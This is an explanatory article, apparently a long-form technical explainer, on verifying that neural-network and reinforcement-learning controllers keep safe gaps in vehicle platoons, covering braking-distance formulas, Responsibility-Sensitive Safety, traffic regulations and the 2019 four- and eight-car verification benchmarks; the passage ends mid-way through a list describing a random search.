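# Verifying that learned controllers keep a safe distance in vehicle platoons

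## Vehicle platoons, learned controllers and what it means to verify one

A vehicle platoon is a line of vehicles, made up of a leader and one or more followers, that drive close together under automatic control. Computers react to a braking vehicle faster than people do, so the gap between vehicles, measured from the front of one to the rear of the one ahead, can be smaller than human drivers could safely keep. Smaller gaps fit more vehicles on the same road and save fuel by reducing air resistance. But with only a few metres between two trucks at motorway speed, a controller that brakes half a second late can cause a collision.

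Engineers have usually written the control rules for platoons by hand. More recently, researchers have also trained neural networks to control platoons using reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. Nobody can tell just by inspecting a trained network how it will behave in every situation, so its safety has to be verified. This means showing that the network never lets a gap between vehicles fall below a safe minimum in any situation that a stated model of the traffic allows.

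### From automated highways to driverless trucks

Robert Fenton's team at Ohio State University built its first automated car in 1962 and worked on automated highways until US federal funding ended in the early 1980s. In 1997 a government-sponsored consortium tested a prototype automated highway on Interstate 15 in San Diego County. From 2009 the European Commission funded SARTRE (Safe Road Trains for the Environment), which aimed to run road trains on ordinary motorways with no special equipment in the road. In its January 2012 demonstration in Barcelona, a truck led three automated cars at up to 90 km/h with gaps of at most 6 metres. At 90 km/h, a 6-metre gap gives a time headway (the gap divided by the follower's speed) of 0.24 seconds.

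The American start-up Peloton Technology tried to turn the idea into a product for freight companies. A driver steered each truck, while the rear truck's throttle and brakes copied the front truck's over a radio link. In a 2013 test in Utah, at 103 km/h with a gap of 11 metres, the rear truck used 10% less fuel and the front truck used 4.5% less.

Savings like these were hard to sustain in ordinary traffic. *Cooperative Truck Platooning on Canadian Public Roads during a Winter Season 2023* reports that the following truck used 5.8% less fuel on flat roads but 10.7% more on hilly ones. When other vehicles cut in and out, it burned 20.6% more than the lead truck. Daimler Trucks had already paused its platooning work in 2019, seeing "no business case". According to SAE International's *Platooning still promising for trucking* (2022), the company found disappointing savings on long US routes,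 and they shrank further each time a platoon broke up and the trucks had to accelerate to re-form it. Volvo Trucks North America dropped its project too. Peloton closed in 2021, and another start-up, Locomation, sold its autonomous trucking business in 2023, according to Lockridge's *Truck Platoon in Operation on I-70* (2025).

Most driverless-truck companies now run single trucks. Aurora opened a driverless service between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, the first with heavy trucks on US public roads, according to S&P Global's *the global rise of autonomous trucks and last mile delivery* (2025). Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that Kodiak aims to remove the safety observer on the same route by the end of 2026.

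Some platoons still run. Lockridge describes a pair of trucks that carried freight for EASE Logistics between Columbus, Ohio, and Indianapolis, with a professional driver in each cab. Roeth, in *Trucking moves closer to autonomy*, reports that the Ohio project covered 24,422 combined miles. The trucks were able to platoon 40% of the time and saved 319 gallons of diesel, worth about $1,200. EASE has since tried driverless trucks as well. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio* (2026) covers two electric trucks without cabs that haul goods between EASE's sites in Marysville.

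Platooning has better prospects in China, mainly because it reduces the number of drivers needed. Pony.ai has permits for truck platoons on two expressways in the Beijing–Tianjin area, with a safety operator in the lead truck and nobody driving the others, according to AAP's *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reported that the head of KargoBot, a rival, told a seminar such convoys could cut labour costs by up to 83% and energy costs by 10%. These are the company's own figures, but the much larger labour saving explains why interest in platooning has continued despite disappointing fuel results. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning*, recommend the same arrangement for North America. They argue that a professional driver in the lead truck can deal with winter roads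 and rare events that driverless systems still handle poorly.

### How a follower keeps its distance

A follower needs few measurements. The controller that Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger (2026) designed in *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* uses three: the gap, the vehicle's own speed, and its speed relative to the vehicle ahead. Speed sensors and a forward-looking radar supply all of them. The controller's output, the command, is a driving or braking force; other designs command an acceleration or a speed. In the common model that Karafyllis, Theodosis and Papageorgiou (2020) use in *Nonlinear Adaptive Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons*, two equations describe each follower:

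- rate of change of the gap = speed of the vehicle ahead − own speed
- rate of change of own speed = commanded acceleration

The designer also has to choose a spacing policy, the rule that sets the target gap. Under a constant-distance policy, the target is the same at every speed. Under a constant-headway policy, it grows with speed and equals a fixed distance plus the distance travelled in a set time, such as one second. A vehicle travels 25 metres in one second at 90 km/h and 10 metres at 36 km/h.

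Keeping a constant distance between vehicles makes better use of the road, but it makes string stability harder to achieve. A platoon is string stable if a disturbance in speed or gap does not grow as it passes back along the platoon. Without string stability, light braking at the front can become hard braking at the rear. Trakas and colleagues cite experiments in which commercially available adaptive cruise control systems amplified speed changes in this way.

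A worked case shows how much the spacing policy matters. Karafyllis and colleagues examine a typical constant-headway controller. With the settings from one of their simulations, and with their distances converted to gaps between 5-metre cars, its rule is:

- acceleration = 0.2 × (gap − target gap) + 1 × (speed of the vehicle ahead − own speed)
- target gap = 28 metres + 1 second × own speed

Suppose the leader's speed swings by 1 m/s above and below its average, with one full swing every 21 seconds. Solving the equations shows that each follower's swing is 96% as large as that of the vehicle ahead, so the tenth follower's speed varies by 0.65 m/s. If the target gap is instead a constant distance and nothing else changes, each follower enlarges the swing by 13%, and the tenth follower's speed varies by 3.3 m/s.

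The difference arises because the target gap under constant headway depends on the follower's own speed. When the vehicle ahead speeds up and the follower does too, the follower's target gap grows, so it accelerates a little less. *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (2017) attributes the damping to this filtering effect. Constant distance can work better if vehicles receive data by radio from the leader or from several vehicles ahead, but then the platoon depends on a link that can lag or drop messages. Delay is also a problem under constant headway. For one family of delayed controllers, *Analysis and experimental validation of decentralized controllers for delayed spacing policies* (2025) proves that the platoon is string stable exactly when the headway is at least twice the delay.

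### How a string-stable platoon can crash

String stability limits how much a disturbance grows from one vehicle to the next, but it does not guarantee a minimum gap between vehicles. Karafyllis and colleagues show this by simulating the constant-headway rule above, which is string stable.

Five cars travelling at 30 m/s come up behind a leader that is slowing from 10 m/s to 1 m/s. The first car starts 20 metres behind the leader, and the others follow at 10 metres, although the target gap at their speed is 58 metres. With these numbers, the rule commands the first car to brake at 27.6 m/s², almost three times the acceleration of gravity and far more than real brakes deliver. The second car has the same speed as the first at that moment, so its rule responds only to the short gap and commands braking at 9.6 m/s². The first car therefore slows much faster than the second, and the second hits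 it.

Their definition of string stability permits this outcome. It bounds a follower's speed variation by that of the vehicle ahead plus an allowance for how far the follower started from its target state, and here the cars started very far from it. On a real road, a driver who cuts in between two trucks can put the rear truck that far from its target state in a second or two.

Starting at the target gap does not guarantee safety either. Trakas and colleagues warn that a platoon that damps small disturbances can still become unsafe in hard braking, because each vehicle's brakes have a limit whatever the controller commands. Capping the commands of a controller designed without that limit may invalidate its safety proof. Their design adds a braking-distance term to the spacing (the next section covers how large a gap this requires). They prove collision avoidance and string stability separately.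 Both results hold for a platoon of any length, given suitable starting states and known bounds on quantities such as road slope, vehicle mass and braking power.

### Why a learned controller needs a separate proof

Trakas and colleagues chose their formula with the proof in mind, whereas in reinforcement learning a training algorithm finds the formula. A program drives a simulated vehicle, at first almost at random, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. The reward might be positive for smooth driving and low fuel use and negative for a small gap. Over many simulated drives, the training algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total reward. The result is a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns the measured state into a speed or acceleration command. This method is attractive because the designer only has to score good driving, without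 working out the rule that produces it.

A large penalty for small gaps makes them rare but cannot rule them out. Training raises the average reward, so frequent small gains can outweigh a rare disaster. Suppose the penalty for a collision is 100 points, and driving a little closer saves fuel worth 0.02 points per drive. If driving closer causes one extra collision in 10,000 drives, the added penalty averages 0.01 points per drive, and the policy that collides more often scores better. A penalty of 1,000 points would reverse that result, but training would still correct behaviour only in situations that came up. The network also issues commands in states that no training drive came near, and no reward has shaped those commands.

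Researchers who verify learned controllers often study platoons, for practical reasons. The physics is simple, with two short equations per vehicle, and the safety condition is just that every gap stays above the threshold. Each extra car adds two state variables, so it is easy to see at what size a method stops working; one benchmark from 2019 comes in four-car and eight-car versions. The stakes are also clear, because a failure means a rear-end collision. Lu and colleagues reviewed 53 major truck crashes and found that following too closely was among the driver errors.

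### A follower with two state variables

One follower behind one car is enough to show what a proof involves. Let the car ahead hold a constant speed. Two numbers then describe the situation: the gap *d*, in metres, and the closing speed *c*, in metres per second, which is how much faster the follower is going than the car ahead. In place of a neural network, take a simple policy that steers the gap towards 25 metres:

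acceleration = 0.1 × (*d* − 25) − 0.7 × *c*

The policy and the vehicles form a closed loop. The policy's command changes the follower's speed, which changes the gap, which in turn changes the next command. Safety depends on the whole loop, so examining the policy alone cannot establish it.

With a threshold of 5 metres, the unsafe set, meaning the states that must never occur, is every state with *d* below 5. If the follower starts with a gap between 20 and 30 metres and a closing speed between −2 and 2 m/s, the reachable set is every state the closed loop can enter from those starts. This policy is simple enough to analyse with algebra. The worst start is a gap of 20 metres with a closing speed of 2 m/s, from which the gap shrinks to 18.6 metres before it recovers. The reachable set therefore contains no unsafe states, and the loop is safe from these starts. However, a follower that starts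 10 metres behind the car and closes at 8 m/s comes within 3.8 metres of it, so the loop is not safe from all starts.

When the loop contains a neural network, the exact reachable set usually can't be computed, so verification tools compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. If this larger set doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the loop is safe. If they do overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may lie outside the exact reachable set. The tools normally work forward in small time steps up to a fixed horizon, and the result holds only for that length of time.

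An inductive invariant removes the time limit. It is a set of states that contains all the starting states, excludes all the unsafe ones, and that the system cannot leave. In the example, this set qualifies:

*d* ≥ 5 and *c* ≤ (*d* − 5) / 5

In words, the gap is at least 5 metres, and at its present closing speed the follower would need at least five seconds to reduce it to 5 metres. The starting states all satisfy this, since the limit on closing speed at 20 metres is 3 m/s and no start exceeds 2 m/s. To show that the follower cannot leave the set, we only need to check the edges. Where the gap is 5 metres, the closing speed is zero or negative, so the gap is not shrinking. Where the closing speed is at its limit, that limit falls at a rate of *c*/5 as the gap shrinks, so the follower stays inside if it brakes at least that hard. Substituting *d* = 5*c* + 5 into the policy gives braking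 of *c*/5 + 2 m/s², which is always enough. This proves that the follower stays in the set forever, without tracing individual journeys.

The same set can also be used to keep an unverified policy safe, even an arbitrary neural network. A shield is a runtime component that replaces the policy's action when that action could lead out of the proved-safe states. Well inside the set, the shield passes every command through. At the edge, with a closing speed of 4 m/s, it enforces braking of at least 0.8 m/s². A real shield has to intervene slightly earlier, because computers act at intervals and brakes take time to respond. With that margin, the vehicles keep a safe gap however badly the network was trained.

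All of this assumes that the car ahead keeps its speed. If it brakes, the closing speed jumps regardless of what the follower does, and the state can leave the set. A proof for that case needs the speed of the car ahead as a third variable and an assumption about how hard that car can brake.

### Testing and verification

An engineer tests a controller by picking starting states and leader manoeuvres, running the closed loop, and checking the gaps. If 1,000 randomly chosen runs all pass, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3 in 1,000 runs of that kind would fail. For a platoon on the road every day, that could still mean frequent crashes. This bound also applies only to the kind of run sampled, so a harder-braking leader or a steeper hill needs new tests.

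Verification covers every run that the model allows, including those that nobody thought to try. This guarantee depends first on the verifier being sound, meaning that it never reports "safe" for an unsafe system. A sound tool may be imprecise. If it put the smallest gap in the example at 16 metres, when the true figure is 18.6, its verdict would be cautious and correct. A tool that checked only the first and last moments of each run would miss the dip in between and put the smallest gap at 20 metres. Its "safe" verdict would be correct for this example, but the tool is unsound because it would also report "safe" for a follower whose gap dipped below 5 metres and then recovered.

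Even a sound verifier only checks equations that describe the vehicles, so it cannot detect that a truck's brakes are weaker than those in the model, or that its radar reports the gap a tenth of a second late. Engineers have to find that out by measuring real vehicles.

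## How large a safe gap must be

A follower keeps a safe gap if it can always stop before it hits the vehicle ahead, however suddenly that vehicle brakes. The gap required depends on the two speeds, the follower's reaction delay and how hard each vehicle can brake. The physics is simple, and most of the disagreement is about which values to use for these quantities.

### Reaction distance and braking distance

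Suppose the leader brakes as hard as it can until it stops. The follower carries on at its old speed for a short delay, while its sensors detect the braking and its own brakes build up pressure. Then it brakes to a stop too. A vehicle that slows from speed *v* at a steady rate *b* averages half its starting speed on the way and covers *v*² / (2 × *b*) metres. To avoid a collision, the follower must start with at least this gap:

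minimum gap = reaction distance + follower's braking distance − leader's braking distance

The leader's braking distance reduces the gap because the leader keeps moving forward while it brakes.

When two vehicles travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the follower starts braking 0.5 seconds after the leader, the follower covers 12.5 metres in that time. If both brake equally hard, their braking distances are the same and a gap of 12.5 metres is enough. If the follower brakes at 5 m/s² and the leader at 7 m/s², the follower needs 62.5 metres to stop after it starts braking and the leader only 44.6, so the minimum gap rises to about 30 metres.

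| Follower's braking | Leader's braking | Delay | Minimum gap at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 0.5 s | 12.5 m |
| 5 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 0.5 s | 30.4 m |
| 5 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 0.1 s | 20.4 m |
| 5 m/s² | stops dead | 0.5 s | 75.0 m |

The difference in brakes adds 17.9 metres, more than the reaction distance, and even a follower that reacted instantly would need that extra space. Reaction distance grows in proportion to speed and braking distance with its square, so the delay matters more at low speeds. With these figures, the two contributions are equal at 17.5 m/s (63 km/h). Truck platoons mostly run faster than that, so their operators gain more from matching the brakes than from quicker electronics.

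### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) gave the best-known version of this formula in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and wanted a rule that engineers could prove a car obeys. They argued that test mileage could not establish safety. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and showing that an automated car is a thousand times safer would take some 30 billion miles. Testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software, including retraining a neural network.

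Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to drive with reasonable care into formulas. For one car behind another in the same lane, with the symbols simplified, the formula is:

minimum gap = *v* × ρ + ½ × *a* × ρ² + (*v* + *a* × ρ)² / (2 × *b*) − *u*² / (2 × *B*)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The symbols are:

- *v*: the follower's speed when the leader starts to brake
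- *u*: the leader's speed at that moment
- ρ (rho): the follower's response time
- *a*: the hardest the follower might accelerate during the response time
- *b*: the least braking the follower is certain to apply afterwards
- *B*: the hardest braking by the leader that the follower allows for

The terms in *a* account for a follower that is speeding up when the leader brakes. With *a* at zero, the formula gives the 30.4 metres above. If the follower might accelerate at 2 m/s² during its half-second response, the minimum rises to 35.7 metres.

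The formula comes with a rule for what the follower must do when the gap is below the minimum, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a dangerous situation. The follower may accelerate at up to *a* for the response time, then must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must not set off until the gap is safe.

The proof is by induction over time. Each dangerous spell begins just as the gap reaches the minimum, so the braking calculation guarantees that the follower can get through it without a collision. The spell ends with a safe gap or with the follower standing still, and the next spell again begins at the minimum. The result has no time limit and holds however the follower drives outside the dangerous spells, so a neural network could make all the driving decisions there.

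*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formalised the rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, and proved that no collision occurs.

The rule extends to platoons because it concerns only a follower and the vehicle directly ahead. If every follower obeys it, a platoon of any length is free of rear-end collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave the front car no duty to make room for a car closing in from behind, because otherwise a car in the middle might have to speed up for the one behind and brake for the one ahead.

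The proof compares the gap at the start with the gap when both vehicles have stopped, which is enough to rule out a collision only if the follower brakes no harder than the leader. If the braking rates in the example are swapped, so that the leader brakes at 5 m/s² and the follower at 7 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the leader has slowed to 22.5 m/s by the time the follower reacts, and the gap shrinks by 2.2 metres in total before the follower's speed matches the leader's. A follower that started 1 metre behind would therefore hit the leader before either vehicle stopped.

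### What a radio link changes

A follower without a radio can't respond until its radar detects the leader slowing. With a radio link, the leader can transmit its brake command, and the follower can start braking almost at once. Cutting the delay from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds shortens the safe gap by 10 metres at 25 m/s.

To save the other 17.9 metres, the vehicles have to coordinate how hard they brake. If every vehicle in the platoon agrees never to brake harder than 5 m/s², which they can all achieve, the minimum gap with a delay of 0.1 seconds falls to 2.5 metres. However, the lead vehicle now needs 62.5 metres to stop instead of 44.6, so it has to leave 17.9 metres more road in front of itself. A pair of trucks therefore saves no road overall, although the second truck saves fuel by following closely. A platoon of six does save road, because the cap shortens the five gaps between vehicles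 and lengthens only the one in front of the leader.

*Provably Safe Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons* (2023) supports this kind of cooperation. It argues that early two-car analyses, which treated the leader as an adversary, may be too conservative when the leader is also under intelligent control. But agreement between the vehicles can't cover every case, because a lead truck that hits an obstacle stops much faster than it could by braking, whatever cap it has accepted.

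The link can also fail or carry false data. Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti (2024), in *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection*, designed a controller for this case. Its basic rule uses only the follower's sensors and accounts for its braking limits. A second term uses radio data to predict the motion of the vehicle ahead, and the controller limits how much this term can change the command. They guarantee that no rear-end collision occurs even if an attacker falsifies the messages, and that the following distance can be arbitrarily small. By the braking formula, a gap near zero at motorway speed is safe only if the delay is negligible and the follower's brakes are at least as good as the leader's, so the guarantee must rest on assumptions of this kind.

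### A safe set for two trucks

Engineers computed minimum gaps for real trucks well before anyone tried to verify a learned platoon controller. *Guaranteeing safety for heavy duty vehicle platooning* (Alam, Gattami and colleagues, 2014) treated the problem as a game between two trucks. The leader brakes or accelerates in whatever way is most likely to cause a collision, and the follower tries to avoid one.

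The state consists of the leader's speed, the gap and the difference in speed. The computation starts from the collision states and works backwards in time to find every state from which the leader can force a collision within 8.33 seconds, which is how long a truck takes to stop from 25 m/s at 3 m/s². A standard toolbox finds the boundary of this region by numerically solving a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. The remaining states form the safe set. The result is conservative because the leader in this model knows in advance how the follower will respond.

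Alam and colleagues assumed a flat road, a mass of 40 tonnes per truck and maximum braking of 3 m/s². They reported three minimum gaps for trucks travelling at the same speed:

- 1.2 metres for identical trucks with no delay, at the 90 km/h limit for heavy trucks
- 13 metres if the leader has stronger brakes (their plot varies braking capacity by 20%)
- 2 metres for identical trucks with a delay of 0.5 seconds

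The 1.2 metres comes from air resistance, which is greater for the leader than for the sheltered follower, so the leader slows slightly faster with the same brakes. The 13 metres is roughly the expected size, since the simple formula gives 17 metres for a follower that brakes at 3 m/s² behind a leader that brakes at 3.6 m/s².

The 2-metre gap is much too small. By the braking formula, a half-second delay at 25 m/s requires a gap of 12.5 metres even with equal brakes. Alam and colleagues calculated that during the delay the gap shrinks by 0.8 metres and the leader becomes 3.25 m/s slower than the follower. They appear to have added the 0.8 metres to the 1.2 metres and left out the speed difference. With their figures for the delay, and both vehicles braking at 3 m/s² afterwards, the follower would need a gap of about 26 metres. Even if the leader brakes at only 3 m/s² during the delay, a follower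 that starts 2 metres behind hits it after 1.6 seconds, at a relative speed of 1.5 m/s.

The team then tested the safe set with two Scania trucks of about 25 tonnes each. For safety, they started the braking with the trucks at least 30 metres apart. To reduce the delay, they had the lead truck's wireless unit send each brake command to both trucks, so the trucks began to brake almost together.

In one run, both trucks braked from 70 km/h at a gap of 30 metres and stopped 37 metres apart. In another, the follower approached at 60 km/h with the leader at 20 km/h, and the trucks started 65 metres apart and stopped 23 metres apart. To compare such runs with the computed safe set, Alam and colleagues shifted each recorded track so that it began at the computed minimum gap. Some shifted tracks, from runs in which the follower was faster, briefly entered the unsafe region, but none ended in a collision.

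No truck braked from 1.2 metres, so these tests support the method more than the distance. The 1.2-metre figure also depends on the follower being sheltered from the wind, and a truck 30 metres behind another gets less shelter than one 1.2 metres behind. The brakes mattered far more. Alam and colleagues had requested braking at 3 m/s², but the lead truck at first reached 4.8 m/s² in the runs that entered the unsafe region. If a leader sustained 4.8 m/s² from 25 m/s while the follower managed only 3 m/s², the follower would need a gap of 39 metres, even with no delay.

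They advise putting the trucks with the strongest brakes at the back. In their tests, a follower with 20–30% more braking capacity kept or widened its gap, and they concluded that a gap of a few decimetres would have been enough. This again depends on a very short delay. With half a second of delay, if the leader brakes at 3 m/s² and the follower brakes 30% harder, the follower still needs a gap of 1.6 metres, because the gap narrows in the middle of the stop.

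The method also requires much more computation for longer platoons, because the amount grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Alam and colleagues wrote equations for any number of trucks but computed safe sets for only two.

### Legal following distances

Traffic laws usually set following distances in seconds or in general terms. Drivers in Austria must be able to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, according to oesterreich.gv.at's *Safety distance*. Drivers with a headway between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds face a fine and an entry on their licence record, and those below 0.2 seconds lose their licence for at least six months. The SARTRE road train, at 0.24 seconds, would have fallen into the first penalty band. CEDR, the association of European road authorities, reports that a European directive sets a minimum headway in road tunnels of two seconds for cars and four seconds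 for heavy goods vehicles. At 25 m/s, four seconds is 100 metres.

Automated vehicles have rules of their own. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on motorway-type roads while a driver remains available to take over. Up to 60 km/h, it requires these minimum gaps:

| Speed | Cars and vans | Buses and heavier trucks |
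|---|---|---|
| 7.2 km/h | 1.0 s (2.0 m) | 1.2 s (2.4 m) |
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s (6.7 m) | 1.6 s (8.9 m) |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s (15.6 m) | 2.0 s (22.2 m) |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s (26.7 m) | 2.4 s (40.0 m) |

Above 60 km/h, the regulation requires the system to keep to the minimum distance in the country where it drives. At any speed, the system must also avoid hitting a leader that brakes at full force, unless that leader has just cut in and left too small a gap.

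The gaps in the table are longer than the braking formula requires. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, records that the extension to heavy vehicles used a minimum braking performance of 5 m/s². With that braking and a half-second delay, a truck at 60 km/h stops in about 36 metres, so at the required gap of 40 metres it would not hit even a leader that stopped instantly. A close platoon could not meet these requirements at low speed, and on the motorway its gap would depend on national law. These figures come from the version that took effect in January 2023. The UN's vehicle forum had further amendments to No. 157 on its agenda for June 2026, according to the Council of the EU.

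At that June meeting, the forum also approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

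The new rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, documented safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. Automated driving systems must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to the law firm Shoosmiths in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*. A proof about following distance could be evidence in the safety case, provided its assumptions match the real vehicles.

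Regulators are also considering the gap as a warning sign once vehicles are in service. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, scored 0.832. The data come from human drivers, so they don't show how dangerous a short gap is under automatic control.

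The United States has helped draft a parallel global regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the federal road safety agency, explains that each country decides through its own process whether to adopt it. US states regulate following distance themselves, and commonly forbid driving closer than is "reasonable and prudent". Several have exempted platoons from that rule, including Georgia, which in 2017 exempted every vehicle in a coordinated platoon except the first. Such an exemption removes the offence without setting another minimum gap, so the operator has to choose a safe distance.

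### Uncertain brakes, roads and slopes

The main criticism of braking formulas concerns their inputs. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, pointed out that braking depends on the road surface, the slope and the condition of each vehicle, and that a follower knows these only roughly. Allowing for the worst combination can make the required gap impractically long. Conditions may also change during the stop.

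In the earlier example, a 5% downhill slope reduces the braking of both vehicles by about 0.5 m/s² and raises the minimum gap from 30 to 34 metres. Unequal grip can raise it much more. If the leader brakes at 7 m/s² on dry road while the follower is on an icy patch and manages only 2 m/s², the minimum is 124 metres. Slopes also make it harder for trucks to hold their gaps before any emergency. Turri, Besselink and Johansson (2015), in *Cooperative look-ahead control for fuel-efficient and safe heavy-duty vehicle platooning*, note that large mass and limited engine power restrict the speeds a heavy truck can follow on hills. The 2014 truck study used a flat road, so it leaves out this effect.

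Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated much of the criticism. They wrote that a follower can't know exactly how hard the car ahead can brake, and that the proof no longer holds if that car brakes harder than the assumed maximum. Raising the maximum makes the rule safer but the gaps longer. Without a maximum, the follower would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. They therefore proposed that regulators set the values, with different ones for robotic and human drivers and for wet, icy or snowy roads.

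Koopman and colleagues suggested dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as a particular surface and slope, and proving safety separately within each. The gap can then be short where conditions are good. The remaining uncertainty is whether the vehicle has correctly recognised its conditions. They also extended the formula to cover collisions partway through a stop, like the one in the example where the follower brakes harder.

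A value set by regulation can determine who is to blame for a crash, but a leader with better brakes can still brake harder than that value. Unlike ordinary drivers, platoon operators can inspect and measure the brakes of every truck. Even so, the Scania trucks exceeded the requested braking by 60% after the team had calibrated them to match. An operator would need to measure that variation and base the gap on its extremes.

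Some proofs exclude the hardest case, in which the vehicle ahead crashes to an almost instant stop. Peng, Bonsangue and Xu (2019), in *Model Checking Longitudinal Control in Vehicle Platoon Systems*, designed a follower without a radio that adjusts its gap to its speed. They verified a simplified model of it with UPPAAL, a tool that checks every possible run of a timed system, but they assumed that such a crash never happens. At 25 m/s, with the delay and brakes of the earlier example, a follower would need a 75-metre gap to cover that case, which is too long for a useful platoon.

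### What each kind of threshold guarantees

If a proof shows that the gap never falls below a fixed threshold, such as 5 metres, the vehicles never collide in any situation the model allows. But a gap above 5 metres at one moment doesn't guarantee that the vehicles won't collide in the next few seconds. If two vehicles are travelling 5 metres apart at 25 m/s, with the delay and unequal brakes of the earlier example, and the leader brakes fully, the follower hits it 1.4 seconds later at a relative speed of 5.4 m/s. The strength of a fixed-threshold proof therefore depends on how hard the leader can brake in the model. If the model's leader brakes only gently, a controller can pass verification with a gap too short to prevent a collision in an emergency stop.

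The distance required by a fixed headway grows with speed, but not fast enough to cover unequal brakes at every speed. If two vehicles travel at equal speed, the follower reacts after half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², and the leader brakes at 7 m/s², the follower needs a headway of 0.5 seconds plus 1/35 of a second for each m/s of speed. One second is enough up to 63 km/h, and 1.5 seconds up to 126 km/h. With equal brakes, a headway equal to the delay is enough at any speed. Headway also does not account for the leader's speed. A follower that approaches a stationary queue at 25 m/s with a one-second headway has 25 metres left but needs 75 to stop. Adding a fixed distance, as a common benchmark for neural cruise controllers does, helps at low speed but still does not account for the leader's speed.

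A braking-based threshold depends on both vehicles' speeds. From any state that meets it, the follower can avoid a collision by braking as the rule prescribes, whatever the leader does within the assumed limits. A shield can use the threshold directly, by passing on the policy's commands while the gap is above the minimum and braking once it is not. The gap may still drop below the minimum while the follower reacts, because the rule only prevents collisions. To keep 5 metres between the vehicles even after an emergency stop, the operator has to add 5 metres to the minimum at every speed.

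## The four-car and eight-car platoon controllers of 2019

It is hard to prove that a neural network stays safe over an unlimited time by analysing the network directly. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) instead trained a network, fitted a short, much simpler program to it, and proved that the program keeps the system safe forever. They then used the program as a shield to override the network's unsafe commands. They tested the method on fifteen control problems, including platoons of four and eight cars.

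In 1,000 simulated runs, the network alone broke the distance limit 8 times with four cars and 40 times with eight. The shield prevented all of these failures. The traffic model seems to be much milder than an emergency stop, so the shield's benefit on a real road may differ.

### The platoon model

The paper prints neither the platoon's equations nor its distance limits. For the model, Zhu and colleagues cite Schürmann and Althoff, in *Optimal Control of Sets of Solutions to Formally Guarantee Constraints*, who in 2017 described a platoon of four cars. The state consists of the leader's position and speed, plus two variables for each follower. One is the margin, meaning how far the gap exceeds a fixed minimum distance. The other is the relative speed, which is the speed of the car ahead minus the follower's own. The cars move as in the common platoon model described earlier, except that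 each car's acceleration is the controller's command plus a disturbance that the controller can't predict. The platoon is safe as long as every margin stays positive. Schürmann and Althoff set these ranges:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Leader's speed at the start | 19.8 to 20.2 m/s |
| Each margin at the start | 0.8 to 1.2 m |
| Each relative speed at the start | −0.2 to 0.2 m/s |
| Commanded acceleration | −10 to 10 m/s² |
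| Disturbance | −1 to 1 m/s² |

Their own controller contained no neural network. It accelerated the platoon from 20 to 22 m/s in one second, and they proved that the margins stayed positive throughout that second. Zhu and colleagues may have used different limits, but the size of the state matches, with eight variables for four cars and sixteen for eight.

In this model, a single controller commands every car, including the leader, and has access to the whole state. Schürmann and Althoff took the idea from *Networked Cooperative Platoon of Vehicles for Testing Methods and Verification Tools*, a benchmark by Ben Makhlouf and Kowalewski (2015) in which the radio network could lose single vehicles or fail completely. The 2017 version leaves out those failures.

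The model also assumes that the leader never brakes hard without the controller's knowledge. The only unexpected change in its acceleration is a disturbance of up to 1 m/s². If the leader's own emergency system braked at 7 m/s² and the follower reacted half a second later, the follower would already have lost 0.9 metres of a 1-metre margin and would be closing at 3.5 m/s. A proof in this model therefore shows that the cars hold their formation against small disturbances, which is a much weaker guarantee than safety in an emergency stop.

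### Fitting a program to the network

Zhu and colleagues trained each platoon network in about 19 minutes with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both networks had three hidden layers, of 500, 400 and 300 neurons. Such a network with eight inputs and four commanded accelerations has about 326,000 adjustable numbers.

The program that stands in for it is far smaller. In its basic form, it computes each car's acceleration as a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant, which takes 36 coefficients for four cars. The paper doesn't print the platoon programs, but the one for an inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller has to keep upright, shows what they look like:

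control action = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity

To find the coefficients, Zhu and colleagues used a random search:

1. Set every coefficient to zero.
2. Pick a small random change to the coefficients. Simulate the system with the change added, and again with it subtracted.
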